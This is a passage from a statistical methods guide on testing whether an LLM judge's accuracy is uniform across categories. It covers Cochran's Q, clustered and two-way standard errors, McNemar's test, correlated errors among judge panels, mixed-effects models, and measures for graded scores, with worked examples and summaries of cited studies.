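Cochran's Q, which Cochran introduced in 1950, corrects for this. Let Cⱼ be the number of correct verdicts in language j, C̄ the average of these numbers, and Rᵢ the number of languages in which the judge is right on prompt i. Then

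Q = k(k − 1) Σ (Cⱼ − C̄)² / Σ Rᵢ(k − Rᵢ)

A prompt that the judge gets right in every language, or wrong in every language, adds nothing to the denominator because it gives no information about which language is harder. If accuracy is uniform, Q approximately follows the same chi-square distribution as before, with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose the 800 items were 200 prompts, each in four languages, with the same 176, 168, 170 and 154 correct verdicts. The differences from the average of 167 are 9, 1, 3 and −13, and their squares add to 260, so the numerator is 12 × 260 = 3,120. If ρ is 0.3, the denominator is about 231, Q is 13.5 and the p-value is about 0.004. The same counts and correlation gave a p-value of 0.17 when each prompt belonged to one category.

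A permutation test for this design shuffles the language labels within each prompt. It gives nearly the same answer and works with small samples. Both methods can be somewhat inaccurate if the judge's outcomes match more often between some languages than others, for example more often between Spanish and Portuguese than between Spanish and Thai. GEE can allow for this.

Translating the same prompts into each language also reduces the number of items a comparison needs. With ρ of 0.3, detecting one language ten points below three others takes about 590 items, or 147 prompts in four languages, instead of 840 unrelated items. The estimate of overall accuracy is less precise, however, because the test includes fewer different prompts. Miller's ratio of 1.88 for MGSM applies to a model's average score over all ten languages, not to comparisons between them.

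The legal data set falls between the two designs, because one question can contribute many pairs to one type of mistake and a few to another. A bootstrap that resamples whole questions fits this structure, as does GEE with questions as the clusters, but Cochran's Q and a single design effect do not.

### Repeated runs on one item

When a tester runs a judge several times on each item, as Yagubyan did, the runs on each item form a cluster. If a tester ran the judge five times on the 800 items and treated the results as 4,000 independent verdicts, the same accuracies would give a chi-square statistic of 47 and a p-value below one in a billion. Repetition alone would produce this result, even if the judge gave the same verdict on every run of an item.

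Miller recommends averaging the runs into one score per item and calculating the standard error from those averages. More runs reduce the randomness in the judge's verdicts but not the variation between items. If the judge's chance of being right were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items, two runs would cut the variance of its measured accuracy by a third and four runs by half. Further runs could never cut it by more than two-thirds. When a judge is fairly consistent, money is better spent on new items than on extra runs.

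An item's average over five runs can fall between right and wrong, so the averages can't be used in the chi-square test. A permutation test or GEE can handle them, with GEE treating items as clusters, or prompts if several items share one. Taking the majority verdict makes each item right or wrong again, but it measures the accuracy of a five-run vote, which is relevant only if the developer will use the judge that way.

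Setting the model's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its output, is not a good substitute. Miller points out that this can change the model's average score and turn variation between runs into variation between items, which averaging cannot reduce.

Reports should also state what they counted, such as prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude 2, which used 328 prompts with five responses to each. Four prompts (1.2%) led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, but the report doesn't give the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful.

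### Hidden near-duplicates

Prompts can also be related in ways the test set doesn't record, because authors reuse templates or write several versions of an idea. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) looked for such groups using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It used the Hopkins statistic to measure how strongly the prompts clustered. This statistic is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clusters. All 15 benchmarks and subsets scored above 0.6, and questions on world history scored highest, at 0.90.

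They then tested two small language models on four sets of adversarial prompts and used a Bayesian model to estimate how many clusters each set contained. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On one set, the two models' success rates were 31% and 21% when every prompt was weighted equally, but 26% and 24% when every cluster was weighted equally.

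The factors of 1.3 to 5.6 are based on counting each cluster as a single sample, although similar prompts can still have different outcomes. The corrected intervals are sometimes narrower than the ordinary ones because they describe average performance on the clusters in the test and leave out the uncertainty about new clusters. A tester needs to include that uncertainty to estimate how a judge will do on future prompts.

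A simpler approach is to use embeddings only to find the groups. The tester groups prompts whose similarity exceeds a threshold, estimates ρ from the judge's outcomes within the groups, and applies the Rao-Scott correction or GEE. Zhou and Li used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.70 (1 means the embeddings point in the same direction) to remove 192 near-duplicates from 3,563 prompts and to check that their paraphrases kept the original meaning. The right threshold depends on the embedding model, so it is sensible to try several and check whether the p-value changes much.

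Near-duplicates cause the most trouble when they are concentrated in one category. If the safety items come from 20 templates and the mathematics items from 200 separate problems, safety accuracy will vary far more than mathematics accuracy from one test set to the next, and the judge's safety score may depend on which templates the test set happens to include.

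## When answers come from the same models or several judges see the same items

Items with unrelated prompts can still depend on one another if one model wrote many of the answers. If that model's answers are concentrated in one category, a judge's accuracy can seem to differ between categories when it does not. Verdicts also depend on one another when several judges decide the same items, and a tester who pools them will overestimate the strength of the evidence.

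### A category filled by one generator

A judge may be less accurate on answers from one generator (the model that wrote them) than on answers from another, for example because the first generator's mistakes are fluent and hard to spot. If that generator wrote most of the answers in a category, the judge's accuracy there will be low whatever the subject.

The 800-item example could have come about this way. Suppose one generator wrote both answers in each pair, and generator D wrote 150 of the 200 instruction-following pairs but only 20 of the 200 in every other category. The correct verdicts might divide as follows:

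| Category | Generator D's pairs | Other generators' pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 15 of 20 (75%) | 161 of 180 (89%) | 176 of 200 (88%) |
| Mathematics | 14 of 20 (70%) | 154 of 180 (86%) | 168 of 200 (84%) |
| Safety | 15 of 20 (75%) | 155 of 180 (86%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Instruction following | 110 of 150 (73%) | 44 of 50 (88%) | 154 of 200 (77%) |
| All four | 154 of 210 (73%) | 514 of 590 (87%) | 668 of 800 (83.5%) |

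The judge is right on about 73% of D's pairs and 87% of the others, and these rates vary little between categories. Its accuracy on instruction following is 77% almost entirely because D accounts for a large share of that category's pairs.

Real judges do treat generators differently. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges decided, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered 8,707 questions correctly. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for each model's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the questions. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

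Some of this apparent favoritism may arise because a judge with no answer key tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself. Real favoritism would affect a test of uniform accuracy in the same way.

### Balancing and stratifying

The best remedy is to balance the generators when building the test set. With five generators and 200 pairs per category, each generator would supply 40 pairs in every category. If a judge has trouble with one generator, its accuracy then drops by a similar amount in every category, and the effect largely cancels out when the categories are compared. Discarding items can upset this balance, so the tester should check it again afterwards. For example, keeping only pairs with one right and one wrong answer removes many mathematics pairs from a generator that is rarely wrong in mathematics.

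When a pair contains answers from two different generators, the judge's accuracy can depend on which generator wrote the better answer. Suppose a judge favors generator X's style, so it is right 95% of the time when X wrote the better answer and 75% of the time when X wrote the worse one. If X wrote the better answer in 80% of one category's pairs and 20% of another's, the judge's accuracy will be 91% in the first category and 79% in the second, even though it judges both in the same way. To prevent this, X should write the better answer in the same share of pairs in every category.

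If the data already exist, the tester can stratify by comparing categories within each generator and then combining the results. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test does this, using the judge's accuracy on each generator to calculate how many correct verdicts to expect in a category. For instruction following, the expected number is 73.3% of D's 150 pairs plus 87.1% of the other 50, or 153.6, and the judge got 154 right. The test adds up the differences between actual and expected counts across generators and compares the totals with their expected variation. The statistic is 1.45 on three degrees of freedom, and the p-value rises from 0.024 to 0.69.

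Stratifying works only if the same generators appear in several categories. If D had written every instruction-following pair and no others, we could not tell from the data whether the judge has trouble with instruction following or with D's answers.

### Clustering by prompt and generator together

When several generators answer each prompt, some items share a prompt and others share a generator. Neither kind of cluster sits inside the other, so an ordinary clustered standard error misses one of them. Two-way clustering includes both. If V is the squared clustered standard error for a given choice of clusters, then

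V(two-way) = V(prompt) + V(generator) − V(prompt and generator)

Items that share both a prompt and a generator contribute to each of the first two terms, so the last term subtracts the duplicate contribution.

The estimate of V(generator) is unreliable when there are few generators. Suppose four generators supply 200 pairs each and a judge's accuracy on them is 90%, 87%, 84% and 73%. The average is 83.5%, and treating the 800 pairs as independent gives a 95% interval of ±2.6 points. That interval is reasonable for answers from these four models, but the tester has only four observations from which to generalize to other models. The four accuracies have a standard deviation of 7.4 points, which gives a standard error of 3.7. Multiplying by 3.18, the t value for four observations, gives an interval of about ±12 points. More pairs from the same models would hardly narrow it.

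According to Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, ordinary clustered standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 20 clusters and need a correction. With fewer than about five models, Lin recommends treating the results as a description of those models only. A fifth generator would therefore not change much. Even the ±12 points assumes that the generators are a random sample of a wider population, whereas testers usually pick whichever models are popular or cheap. It is safer to name the generators and limit the claim to them.

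### Comparing two judges on the same items

Shared items are an advantage when a tester compares two judges, provided the test takes the pairing into account. Suppose two judges decide the same 600 items. Judge A makes 21 errors and Judge B makes 33, with 18 in common:

| | Judge B right | Judge B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A right | 564 | 15 |
| Judge A wrong | 3 | 18 |

Two judges saw the same 600 items, and one made 21 errors while the other made 33. An ordinary chi-square test gives a statistic of 2.79 and a p-value of 0.095, so the difference is not significant, but the test assumes that the 1,200 verdicts came from 1,200 different items. If the judges' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about one item.

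McNemar's test uses only the 18 items on which one judge was right and the other wrong. If the judges were equally accurate, each of these items would be as likely to favor A as B, like a coin toss. They favor A by 15 to 3. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816) / 2¹⁸ = 0.0075

The evidence that A is more accurate is now fairly strong. Items that both judges got right or both got wrong do not affect the p-value, but they do count in the total used to calculate the difference in accuracy, which is 12 out of 600, or two percentage points. The 95% interval for this difference is about 0.6 to 3.4 points if the analysis accounts for pairing and −0.3 to 4.3 if it does not.

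McNemar's test still assumes that items are independent. If several items share a prompt, the tester can score each item +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise, then average the scores and compute a standard error clustered by prompt. Comparing these averages across categories also shows whether A's lead over B varies.

### Pooling verdicts from several judges

Judges tend to make mistakes on the same items, so when nine judges grade the same 800 items, each extra judge adds less evidence than 800 new items would. A chi-square test on all 7,200 verdicts ignores this because it treats every verdict as independent.

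Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine language models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference labels for the 1,000 items were the majority views of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula for the effective sample size, applied to judges instead of items, gives

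9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

At that correlation, the 7,200 verdicts would estimate the judges' average accuracy about as precisely as 1,740 independent verdicts. Adding more judges, however many, would raise that number only to about 2,050. The result would also describe only the judges' average accuracy, which can be equal across categories even when each judge's own accuracy varies between them.

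All nine judges were wrong on 51 of Kohli's items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The strength of the dependence also varied with the correct answer, with the nine judges equivalent to as few as 1.85 independent judges on contradictions and as many as 2.40 on neutral pairs. Applying the same correction to every category could therefore overcorrect some and undercorrect others.

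Using judges from different companies reduces their shared errors only a little. In Kohli's data, the error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families, and each of the three most similar pairs of judges combined models from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, found a larger gap, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Even so, its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

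Wrong reference labels can exaggerate these correlations. Suppose two judges are each right 90% of the time on two-way choices and their mistakes are unrelated. If 7% of the labels are wrong, both judges will be marked wrong on most of the mislabeled items because both chose the right answer, and their measured errors will have a correlation of 0.32. Wrong labels probably don't explain most of Kohli's result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent judges on the items where at least 80% of people agreed on the label.

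Judges of different designs also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied classifiers that output a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They took the 12 most confident errors that one classifier, Perplexity's Decider, made on each of seven test sets, 84 in all. Three language models judged the same items, and 218 of their 252 verdicts repeated the Decider's wrong answer. About 121 would have done so if the errors had been independent, based on how often each model gave that wrong answer on similar items. For another classifier, Jev, 242 of the models' 252 verdicts repeated its wrong answer.

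The pattern did not hold on a set of essays by language learners, where the three models were wrong every time but repeated the Decider's exact answer no more often than expected. The human labels may also partly explain the pattern. Most of Jev's confident errors were on items where the human raters disagreed with one another, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible minority views.

Shared errors limit the accuracy of a panel vote. On 1,000 items from RewardBench, the majority vote of Kohli's nine judges was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise found no panel significantly better than its most accurate member.

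### Sixty judge designs on 600 items

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 judges made by combining ten language models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge saw the same 600 difficult questions with the correct answers, and decided whether another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had answered them correctly. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, ranging from 92.7% to 98.3%.

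The judges' errors differed much more than their accuracies. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong answers it accepted. This share ranged from 41% to 97% across models, and fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. Wrongly accepted answers fell from about 330 to 249 in 12,000 verdicts, while wrongly rejected answers rose from about 76 to 226. Some of those rejections may have followed instructions, because the longest prompt told judges to reject answers with a critical error in the reasoning.

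The study used chi-square tests for accuracy and leniency, which is questionable because all 60 judges saw the same items. For two individual judges, the chi-square test ignores the pairing and can easily miss a difference, as in the example with 21 and 33 errors. Pooling 20 judges per prompt creates the opposite risk, a false positive, because an item that becomes harder under one prompt may cause many models to err at once. A chi-square test on all 36,000 verdicts would give a p-value of 0.005 for the effect of the prompt on accuracy, whereas the paper reports no significant effect, so the result depends heavily on how the tester groups the verdicts.

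The problem is worse for leniency. An item's reference label is fixed, so every error on that item is of the same kind, either a wrong acceptance or a wrong rejection. The judges made 1,267 errors, and 1,004 of them were on 47 items. For estimating overall leniency, the 1,267 errors provide no more information than about 73 independent ones would. The evidence for the prompt's effect is still convincing, because leniency fell in nine of the ten models. If the prompt had no effect and the models were independent, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 2% of the time.

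Vaugrante and Hagendorff used Cochran's Q to analyze switches, meaning items whose verdict changes when one design choice changes. This test accounts for the pairing, but it measures whether some judges are right more often than others, so switches in opposite directions cancel out. Changing the reasoning effort altered 13.5% of verdicts on the 47 most disputed items, yet the result was not significant. This suggests that the switches were roughly balanced, not that they were rare. To find out whether 13.5% is a lot, a tester could run the same judge twice with identical settings and count how often its verdicts differ.

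The reference labels are another weakness. For 553 of the 600 items, at least 90% of the 60 judges agreed, and their majority verdict became the label. On the 429 unanimous items, every judge was therefore correct by definition. The judges were shown the correct answers, so shared mistakes were probably less common than in Kohli's test, but any would be scored as correct. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that this weakens their findings on accuracy.

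Using one generator also makes it hard to tell why the most lenient judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, is lenient. About 97% of its errors were wrong answers it accepted, and it was right on only 34% of the disputed items, compared with an average of 64%. It may favor answers from a related Gemini model, or it may be lenient toward answers from any model. Adding answers from another company's model would help distinguish these explanations.

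Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend combining two or three models, which seems to conflict with the poor results for panels. In a separate task, where judges rated the tone of sentences, averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the average bias by more than a third, because some models tended to rate too high and others too low. Averaging does not help with mistakes that the models share.

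### A mixed-effects model

A mixed-effects logistic regression can handle prompts, generators and judges in one analysis. It models the probability P that a verdict is correct through the log-odds, the logarithm of P / (1 − P):

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β(category) + u(prompt) + v(generator) + w(judge)

Each category has a fixed effect, β, because the tester wants to compare those specific categories. The other terms are random effects. The model treats u, v and w as draws from normal distributions centered on zero and estimates how widely each varies. A prompt with a negative u is harder than average for every judge, and a judge with a positive w is more accurate than average in every category. If a prompt has several items and several judges decide each one, the model also needs a random effect for the item. Ordered versions of the model handle graded scores.

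In the 800-item example, 88% accuracy on factual questions corresponds to log-odds of 1.99, and 77% accuracy on instruction following corresponds to 1.21. The difference of 0.78 means the odds of a correct verdict are about 2.2 times as high on factual questions. These figures ignore the random effects. When prompts vary a lot in difficulty, β describes the judge's performance on a prompt of average difficulty rather than its overall accuracy. If the standard deviation between prompts is 1.5 in log-odds, a judge that is 88% accurate on a typical prompt is only about 82% accurate overall. The tester should convert results back into average accuracies before reporting them.

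To test whether accuracy is uniform across categories, the tester fits the model with and without the category term. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and the tester compares it with the chi-square distribution used in the ordinary overall test. With no random effects, this procedure is the G-test.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this kind to test whether written explanations help a judge assess energy forecasts. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote explanations and judged both sets, which made it possible to separate a judge's overall accuracy from any preference for its own text. With only two judges, the researchers sensibly treated the judge as a fixed effect and kept a random effect for each of the 60 forecasts. In their first experiment, accuracy ranged from 36% to 42% across five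 sets of information, and the differences were not statistically significant (likelihood-ratio statistic 1.58 on four degrees of freedom, p = 0.81).

### How much items and judges contribute

The model also estimates how much of the variation in the results comes from each source. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) measured how far a run of earlier verdicts in a conversation shifts a judge's next one. Differences between the 63 items accounted for 6.6% of the variance in that shift, and differences between the 12 models accounted for 2.6%. Neither explained the remaining variance, about 91%.

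Even these small shares matter, because the uncertainty in an average depends on each share divided by the number of units behind it. Temkit had 8,387 observations, so the leftover variance contributes 0.908/8,387, or about 0.0001. The items contribute 0.066/63, or 0.0010, and the models 0.026/12, or 0.0022. For a claim about new items and new models, roughly two-thirds of the uncertainty comes from having only 12 models, and the 8,387 observations give about as much precision as 300 independent ones.

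Temkit measured a shift in verdicts rather than their correctness. Items can explain a much larger share of the variance in correctness. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's error counts imply that this share is at least a quarter, though some of it comes from how they set the labels.

### When judges have different weak categories

The basic model assumes that the gap between two categories, in log-odds, is the same for every judge. Real judges don't fit this assumption. In RewardBench 2, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the reward model PGRM on mathematics but trailed it on Focus. Adding a category-by-judge interaction lets the gaps differ from judge to judge. With four categories and three judges, the interaction adds (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 parameters, and a likelihood-ratio test with six degrees of freedom checks whether the gaps differ between judges.

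With many judges, the tester can use random slopes, which treat each judge's pattern across categories as a random deviation from the average pattern. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) includes a similar term for how much each judge departs from the shared effect of a change in presentation.

Leaving out random slopes can make the p-value for a claim about judges in general far too small. Suppose ten judges are on average five points more accurate on mathematics than on safety, but this gap varies between judges with a standard deviation of eight points. The standard error of the average gap is then at least 8/√10, or 2.5 points, however many items they judge, so the p-value is at least about 0.08. A model without random slopes leaves out this variation between judges, so with thousands of verdicts it could give a p-value near zero.

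However, random slopes need a lot of data. With four categories, the model has to estimate four variances and six correlations, and five judges are far too few for that. The software may then fail to converge (find no stable solution) or report a singular fit, in which it estimates a variance as zero or a correlation as exactly 1 or −1. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025), a study of how language models judge "if" statements, ran into this problem and kept only random intercepts, which let the average level vary but not the pattern.

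Lin recommends including random slopes where the design calls for them and simplifying only if the model fails to converge. A reasonable order is to remove the correlations first, then the slopes. A singular fit does not show that the judges have the same pattern, since there may be too few of them to tell. If the slopes must be removed, the tester should treat the judges as fixed effects and limit the conclusion to those judges.

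A different failure occurs when the judge makes no errors in a category. The log-odds of a correct verdict are then infinite, so the estimate keeps growing until the software stops. The tester can add a mild prior that rules out extreme values, or return to a permutation test that keeps each prompt's verdicts together.

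## Judges that give graded scores

When a judge gives graded scores, a tester measures its error on each answer, which is the judge's score minus the reference score. Counting only exact matches would treat a 7 and a 1 as equally wrong when people gave the answer 6 out of 10. The tester must also decide which property of the errors should be equal across categories.

### Three kinds of equal accuracy

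The average error measures leniency. It is positive if the judge scores too high and negative if it scores too low. The mean absolute error measures how far off a typical score is in either direction. Ranking ability is how well the judge puts answers in the right order. A tester can measure it with a correlation or by counting how often the better of two answers gets the higher score.

Suppose a judge scores four answers in each of three categories, and people gave the four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 in every category:

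| Category | Judge's scores | Average error | Mean absolute error | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 4, 6, 8, 10 | +2 | 2 | 6 of 6 |
| Mathematics | 4, 2, 8, 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 of 6 |
| Safety | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 |

On each measure, two categories are equal and the third differs. The category that differs is factual questions for average error, safety for absolute error and mathematics for ranking.

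The right measure depends on how the developer will use the scores. Picking the best of several answers to one prompt requires only good ranking, because adding two points to every answer's score doesn't change the winner. If the developer instead accepts every answer that scores at least 7, the judge needs to be equally lenient in every category, or the standard will be lower in some than in others.

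Judges that rank responses about equally well can differ greatly in leniency. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models scored 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average errors ranged from 30 points too high to 189 points too low.

One judge's leniency can also vary between kinds of essay. On four sets of 350 English essays, Qwen3-32B scored lower than the human raters by 23%, 8%, 32% and 1% of the score range. The average scores of the two trained human raters differed by at most 1%. Sampling error is far too small to explain why Qwen's gap varied so much between sets, though the sets also had different scoring guides.

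The average error can differ between categories just because the answers differ in quality. Suppose a judge avoids extreme scores, so its score is always 3 plus half the true score. Its scores will average one point too high in a category where the true scores average 4, and one point too low where they average 8.

Comparing only answers with similar human scores helps, but errors in the human scores can produce the same pattern. If one person scores an essay very low, that score is probably a little too low, so a second rater will tend to score it higher. Sunkavalli therefore grouped the English essays by one human rater's scores and measured the judges' errors against the other rater's scores. On two of the four sets, all 11 judges tested were still relatively harsher on better essays. The pattern was absent on the third set and mostly reversed on the fourth.

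### Why correlation and kappa change when the judge does not

A correlation depends on how much the true scores vary as well as on how accurate the judge is. Suppose a judge's score, on a scale of 0 to 100, is the true score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10. If the true scores have a standard deviation of s, the correlation between the two is

r = s / √(s² + 10²)

The correlation is 0.89 in a category where s is 20 and 0.45 in one where s is 5, although the judge's mean absolute error is about 8 points in both. The correlation is lower in the second category because the answers are so similar in quality that random errors often reverse their order.

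In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), GPT-4o graded several models' answers to questions from Japan's national school tests. The accuracy scores it gave the models had a correlation with human grading of 0.90 in science, 0.60 in mathematics and about zero in Japanese. The paper attributes the Japanese result partly to having only four questions and partly to range restriction, because human graders scored all the models near 25%, which left little variation to correlate.

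A low correlation is still a useful warning to a developer who needs to rank answers of similar quality, but it doesn't show that the judge makes larger errors in that category. To compare ranking ability fairly across categories, the tester can use pairs of answers with the same gap in true score. With a gap of 20 points, the judge in the example orders 92% of pairs correctly in both categories.

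Ties can also distort measures of ranking. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) compared five scoring formats for choosing training data. When judges gave only yes-or-no verdicts, several answers tied for the top score on 77–78% of prompts, so the final choice was mostly random. Yet this format scored best of the five on Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that discounts ties, and worst on tau-a, a related measure that does not. If a judge gives many more ties in one category, tau-b could hide the problem.

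Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, depends on the mix of answers for a similar reason. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and fails 90% of bad ones. It agrees with the reference labels 90% of the time, whatever the share of good answers. If half the answers are good, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If 95% are good, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.43.

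Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) show an even larger change in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two examiners judged whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding, based on the dogs' left eyes. They agreed on 53, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the dogs passed. When the researchers altered the data to balance passes and fails, keeping the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses on a graded scale, also depends on how varied the scores are.

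### Two judges on five kinds of question

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports correlation and mean absolute error by category. A version of GPT-2, a small, old language model, wrote three answers to each of 100 questions, 20 per category. Nine people and two AI judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored every answer from 0 to 100.

| Category | Correlation: LLaMA | Correlation: Qwen | Mean absolute error: LLaMA | Mean absolute error: Qwen |
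|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.592 | 0.678 | 25.79 | 19.46 |
| Mathematics | 0.026 | 0.506 | 35.95 | 17.32 |
| Instruction following | 0.462 | 0.154 | 24.64 | 16.39 |
| Writing | 0.156 | 0.132 | 26.64 | 21.71 |
| Reasoning | 0.076 | 0.130 | 25.52 | 18.34 |

LLaMA has its lowest correlation and largest absolute error on mathematics. Its correlation on reasoning is nearly as low, but its absolute error there is about the same as on factual questions. The two measures conflict more for Qwen. Its errors are smallest on instruction following, where its correlation is only 0.154, and its correlation is highest on factual questions, where its errors are the second largest.

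Range restriction may explain part of this. For example, GPT-2 probably wrote few good answers to the reasoning questions, so the human scores there may cluster near the bottom. Tiwari does not report how spread out the human scores were in each category, so we can't tell how much this matters.

Each figure is based on only 60 answers, and Tiwari gives no intervals by category. A rough overall test of equal correlations first converts each correlation r to

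z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Each category's z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). If the true correlation is the same in every category, the sum of (n − 3)(z − z̄)² over the categories, where z̄ is the average z, roughly follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of categories minus one. For LLaMA the sum is 18.8 and the p-value is about 0.001. If answers to the same question have an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the p-value is about 0.02. LLaMA's correlation with people therefore probably varies by category.

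A similar test works for the absolute errors, using the standard errors implied by Tiwari's overall intervals. LLaMA's p-value is about 0.005, or 0.05 with the same allowance for shared questions, and almost all of the difference between categories comes from mathematics. Qwen's p-value is 0.37, so there is little evidence that the size of its errors differs between categories, although its correlations clearly do (p ≈ 0.006 after the allowance).

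### Testing errors by category

With the individual scores, a tester can use the Kruskal-Wallis test. The tester ranks all N errors from lowest to highest, ignoring category, and then compares the average rank in each category, R̄ᵢ, with the overall average:

H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × Σ nᵢ(R̄ᵢ − (N + 1)/2)²

nᵢ is the number of answers in category i. If the errors have the same distribution in every category, H roughly follows the chi-square distribution used in the overall test. Whole-number scores produce many tied errors, so software divides H by a correction factor.

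The test checks for uneven leniency when run on the signed errors and for uneven precision when run on the absolute errors. In the example with 12 answers, the absolute errors are 0 for the four safety answers and 2 for the other eight, which gives an H of 11.0 after correcting for ties and a p-value of 0.004. The signed errors give an H of 5.1 and a p-value of 0.08.

Twelve answers are too few for the chi-square approximation, so a permutation test is safer. Shuffling the absolute errors across categories gives a result as uneven as the real one only when all four zeros fall in one category, which has a probability of 3/495, or about 0.006.

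A permutation test can compare average errors directly. Kruskal-Wallis compares ranks, which makes it less sensitive to a few very large errors, but differences in the shape of the distributions can affect its result. It also assumes that answers are independent, so if several answers share a prompt, the tester should use the permutation test and shuffle whole prompts.

The scale should be the same in every category. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), switching GPT-5-mini from a 0–5 scale to a 0–10 scale raised its average score by 0.3 points out of 100 on one benchmark and lowered it by 4.1 on another.

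### Ordered logistic regression

Averaging errors assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that this may be wrong. Moving from 5 to 6 might require a much larger improvement in the answer than moving from 9 to 10. Averages can also hide leniency near the top of the scale, because a judge can't give more than 10 to an answer that already deserves 10.

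Ordered logistic regression avoids both problems by treating the score as a rough reading of a continuous hidden quantity. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use it in a framework for assessing judges that they developed at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The model is

logit P(scoreᵢ ≤ j) = cⱼ − φᵢ

φᵢ = β₀ + β₁(graderᵢ)

The logit is the log-odds. The hidden quantity φ is higher for better answers and more lenient graders, and the cutpoints c divide it into scores. Suppose the cutpoint between 6 and 7 is 1. If φ is also 1, the chance of a score of 7 or more is 50%. A grader who is more lenient by 0.5 raises the chance to 62%.

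The model estimates the cutpoints from the data, so the steps can have different sizes. In one of Dubois and colleagues' examples, the step from 6 to 7 is 1.82 units wide and the step from 9 to 10 is only 0.62.

To check whether judges favor particular models' answers, Dubois and colleagues add a term for the model that wrote the answer and an interaction, which lets the effect of the grader depend on that model. Replacing the model with the category gives a test of uniform leniency:

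φᵢ = β₀ + β₁(graderᵢ) + β₂(categoryᵢ) + β₃(graderᵢ, categoryᵢ) + u(answerᵢ)

The graders are the judge and the people who supplied the reference scores. β₁ measures the judge's overall leniency, and β₂ accounts for answers being better in some categories than in others. β₃ shows whether the gap between the judge's scores and the people's scores changes with the category. The last term is a random effect, as in the mixed-effects models for shared items, because the judge and the people score the same answers.

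If the judge is 0.4 units more lenient than people on mathematics and 1.2 units more lenient on safety, the difference between the gaps is 0.8. The judge's odds of giving a 7 or more, relative to people's odds, are then e⁰·⁸ ≈ 2.2 times as high on safety as on mathematics. To test all the categories at once, the tester fits the model with and without β₃ and compares the two fits with a likelihood-ratio test. With one judge, one set of human scores and four categories, the test has three degrees of freedom.

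Dubois and colleagues use Bayesian estimation and compare models by how well they predict scores left out of the fitting. They also use partial pooling, in which each grader's effect comes from a distribution shared by graders of the same type. The fewer scores a grader has given, the more its estimate is pulled toward the group average.

Partial pooling also suits small categories. Suppose the judge's extra leniency varies between categories with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the raw estimate for one category is 1.0. If that estimate has a standard error of 0.5, pooling reduces the estimate to 0.5. If the standard error is 0.15, the estimate falls only to 0.92. Pooling keeps the tester from overreacting to a category with 20 answers, but it can also make a small category that really is unusual look ordinary. With only four categories, the data provide little information about how much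 leniency varies, so the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions.

All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated scores and imagine a researcher checking a judge against her own grades. They show how to use the method but give no evidence about real judges. In one example, the graders agree less than they would by chance. Their agreement rises substantially once the statistical model removes each grader's general leniency, so they differed mainly in how strict they were. A correlation or kappa alone would not have revealed this.

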